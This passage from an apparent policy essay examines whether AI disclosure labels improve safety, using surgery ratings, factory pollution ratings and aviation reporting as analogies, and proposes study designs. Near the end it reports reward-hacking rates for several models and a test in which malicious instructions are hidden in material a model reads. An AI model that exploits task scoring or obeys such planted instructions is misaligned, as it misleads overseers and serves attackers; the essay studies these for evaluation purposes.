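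Peterson and co-authors (1998) did not find this pattern. They reported that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery among elderly patients fell by 33 percent in New York, compared with 19 percent nationally. They found no increase in New Yorkers leaving the state for the operation, which would have been a sign that local surgeons were turning them away. The two studies used different comparisons and counted different patients. Dranove and colleagues' approach seems better suited to detecting selection, because it includes people who had heart attacks but never got surgery.

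For AI developers, the equivalent of avoiding sick patients would be avoiding hard tests. A company could run only the tests its model is likely to pass, or keep out testers known for getting past safeguards. A label should therefore give credit for tests that someone else chose.

The surgery ratings also show that those being graded may respond even without pressure from customers. Kolstad (2013) found that Pennsylvania surgeons responded four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their colleagues as they did to profit. If AI safety staff respond the same way, giving engineers a detailed comparison could do more to improve safety than giving the public a letter grade.

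### Colors for factories

Indonesia's pollution ratings are among the most successful examples. In 1995, the government began rating factories' water pollution by color. Factories that did better than the law required got gold or green, those that complied got blue, those that fell short got red, and the worst got black. Of the first 187 factories rated, 121 got red or black. The government first praised the best few in public and gave the others about six months to improve before it named them.

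García, Sterner and Afsah (2007) estimated that the program cut two standard measures of organic water pollution by about 32 percent, a large effect for a program that imposed no new limits. Factories that had been breaking the rules responded most. The estimate is less certain than one from an experiment, because the government did not choose the factories at random and relied partly on the factories' own readings.

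A private rating of India's large pulp and paper mills, run by the nonprofit Centre for Science and Environment, also had some success. Powers, Blackman and colleagues (2011) found that the dirtiest mills reduced their pollution afterward but the cleaner ones did not. Wan and colleagues similarly suggest that a rating gives AI companies a reason to leave the bottom but not to reach the top.

In 2017, the Indian state of Maharashtra began rating factories from one to five stars based on the particulate matter in their chimney smoke. Researchers planned to compare randomly chosen factories with and without published ratings, which would be a stronger design than Indonesia's. There is no well-established estimate of the scheme's effect to compare with Indonesia's 32 percent, so for now it is useful mainly as an example of how to test a label.

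All three programs graded pollution or environmental performance. Under Indonesia's color ratings, a factory would have gained little by describing its waste more fully without changing what it discharged. An AI transparency label would reward a developer for fuller disclosure even if its safety practices stayed the same, so these results support grading safety more than they support grading disclosure.

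### The penalty for looking harder

Disclosure could make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose two developers' models each have 20 serious flaws, and each round of testing has a 20 percent chance of finding any given flaw. The first developer runs two rounds, the second runs eight, and both fix 90 percent of the flaws they find. On average, the second developer would have about 17 flaws to disclose and 5 left unfixed, while the first would have about 7 to disclose and 14 left unfixed.

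| | Two rounds | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found and reported | About 7 | About 17 |
| Flaws left after fixes | About 14 | About 5 |

A reader who compared the system cards would see 7 flaws in one and 17 in the other, and would probably choose the wrong model. If customers and journalists react this way, the second developer has a reason to cut its testing to two rounds. It could then publish all its findings on time and keep its Tier 1 grade.

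The same thing happens in hospitals. Bilimoria et al. (2013) studied blood clots after surgery, which hospitals find by scanning patients. Hospitals that scanned the least reported 5 clots per 1,000 patients, and those that scanned the most reported 13.5. Hospitals that scored well on general quality also did more to prevent clots, but tended to report higher clot rates. A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate could easily have picked one that scanned few patients.

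The law can also discourage companies from testing for risks. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 AI companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. They suggest that good capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could invite lawsuits from people the model harms. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) showed in an economic model that a duty to disclose known risks can discourage companies from learning about them, because a company can't be made to disclose what it doesn't know. This is a reason to require the tests as well as the disclosure.

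### Rewards for bad news

The simplest remedy is to base credit for a test result on how hard the developer looked for flaws, whether the result is good or bad. The developer with 17 flaws should get more credit than the one with 7, because it ran four times as many rounds of testing. The label could also show how many of the reported flaws the company had fixed and retested. A flat bonus for each admitted flaw would be a mistake, because a company could collect points for trivial ones. The company would do better to file its test plan before testing begins, so that a scorer can check whether it reported everything it set out to measure.

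Aviation has used a similar idea since the 1970s. American pilots who accidentally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or crimes, and an AI label could make the same exceptions.

Fines alone would probably not deter deliberate false statements. Suppose a false figure earns Brightwater, the hypothetical company that hid 28 successful attacks, an extra $5 million in profit, and there is a 10 percent chance that anyone finds out. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would cost it $100,000 on average. To outweigh the profit, the fine would have to exceed $50 million, or $10 million if the chance of discovery were 50 percent. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which could cost Brightwater far more than the fine. Spot checks matter because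 raising the chance of discovery can deter false statements as much as a much larger fine would. Companies that fear very large fines may also publish fewer figures.

Spot checks were part of the system that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. A label's spot checks should cover conduct as well as documents. If Halden reports that only 20 employees can now copy its weights, the auditor could have an employee outside that group try to copy them.

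Changing the indicators makes it harder for companies to prepare for particular questions. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* reports that some companies satisfied only the least demanding indicators, and it discusses the risk that companies will game the index or use it to look more open than they are. But the 2025 edition changed so many indicators that its scores are hard to compare with earlier ones. A 30-item label could keep 20 items fixed and replace 10 each year, and the operator could announce the new subjects in advance.

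### What would settle the question?

Disclosure grades would be useful to buyers if they predicted safety, even if they didn't make developers safer. The same care that leads a company to write good reports may also lead it to test thoroughly and build good safeguards. To find out whether grades predict safety, researchers would need safety results that don't come from the developers.

Such results are starting to appear. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, has launched a tracker with 17 measures of risk, according to UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch story. One measure is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent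 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The Future of Life Institute's summer index had given OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same B- for Information Sharing, so that grade would not have helped anyone predict the difference. The ranking also changes on another test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading. Two of Google DeepMind's other models did best, with attacks succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore choose how to measure safety before they see the results, or they could find a test to support either conclusion.

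A proper study would also need to record:

- each model's disclosure grade, fixed before the independent tests begin
- the exact version tested, with its normal safeguards on
- the model's capabilities, its release date and whether its weights are public
- serious incidents after release, with some measure of how widely people used the model.

The small number of developers makes it hard to test whether better grades go with safer models. With 12 companies, a correlation weaker than about 0.58 could easily be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 85 independent cases. Counting several models from each company would help less than it seems to, because a company usually builds its models with the same staff and methods. Following the same companies for several years would be more informative, since researchers could see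 whether a company's models became safer after its grade improved.

Even that would not show that the grade was the cause. To test this, the label's operator could randomize, as Maharashtra did. It could list 40 safety practices, such as limits on who can copy a model's weights, and draw 20 at random to include in the label. Auditors would confidentially check all 40 at every developer before the label started and again a year later. With 12 developers, that would give 480 pairs of checks, although those within one company would be related.

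If the auditors found more improvement in the 20 graded practices than in the other 20, the label would have changed what companies do. If only the published descriptions improved, it would have changed only the documents. The auditors should also check whether the ungraded practices got worse, because a company could improve its grades by taking staff away from them.
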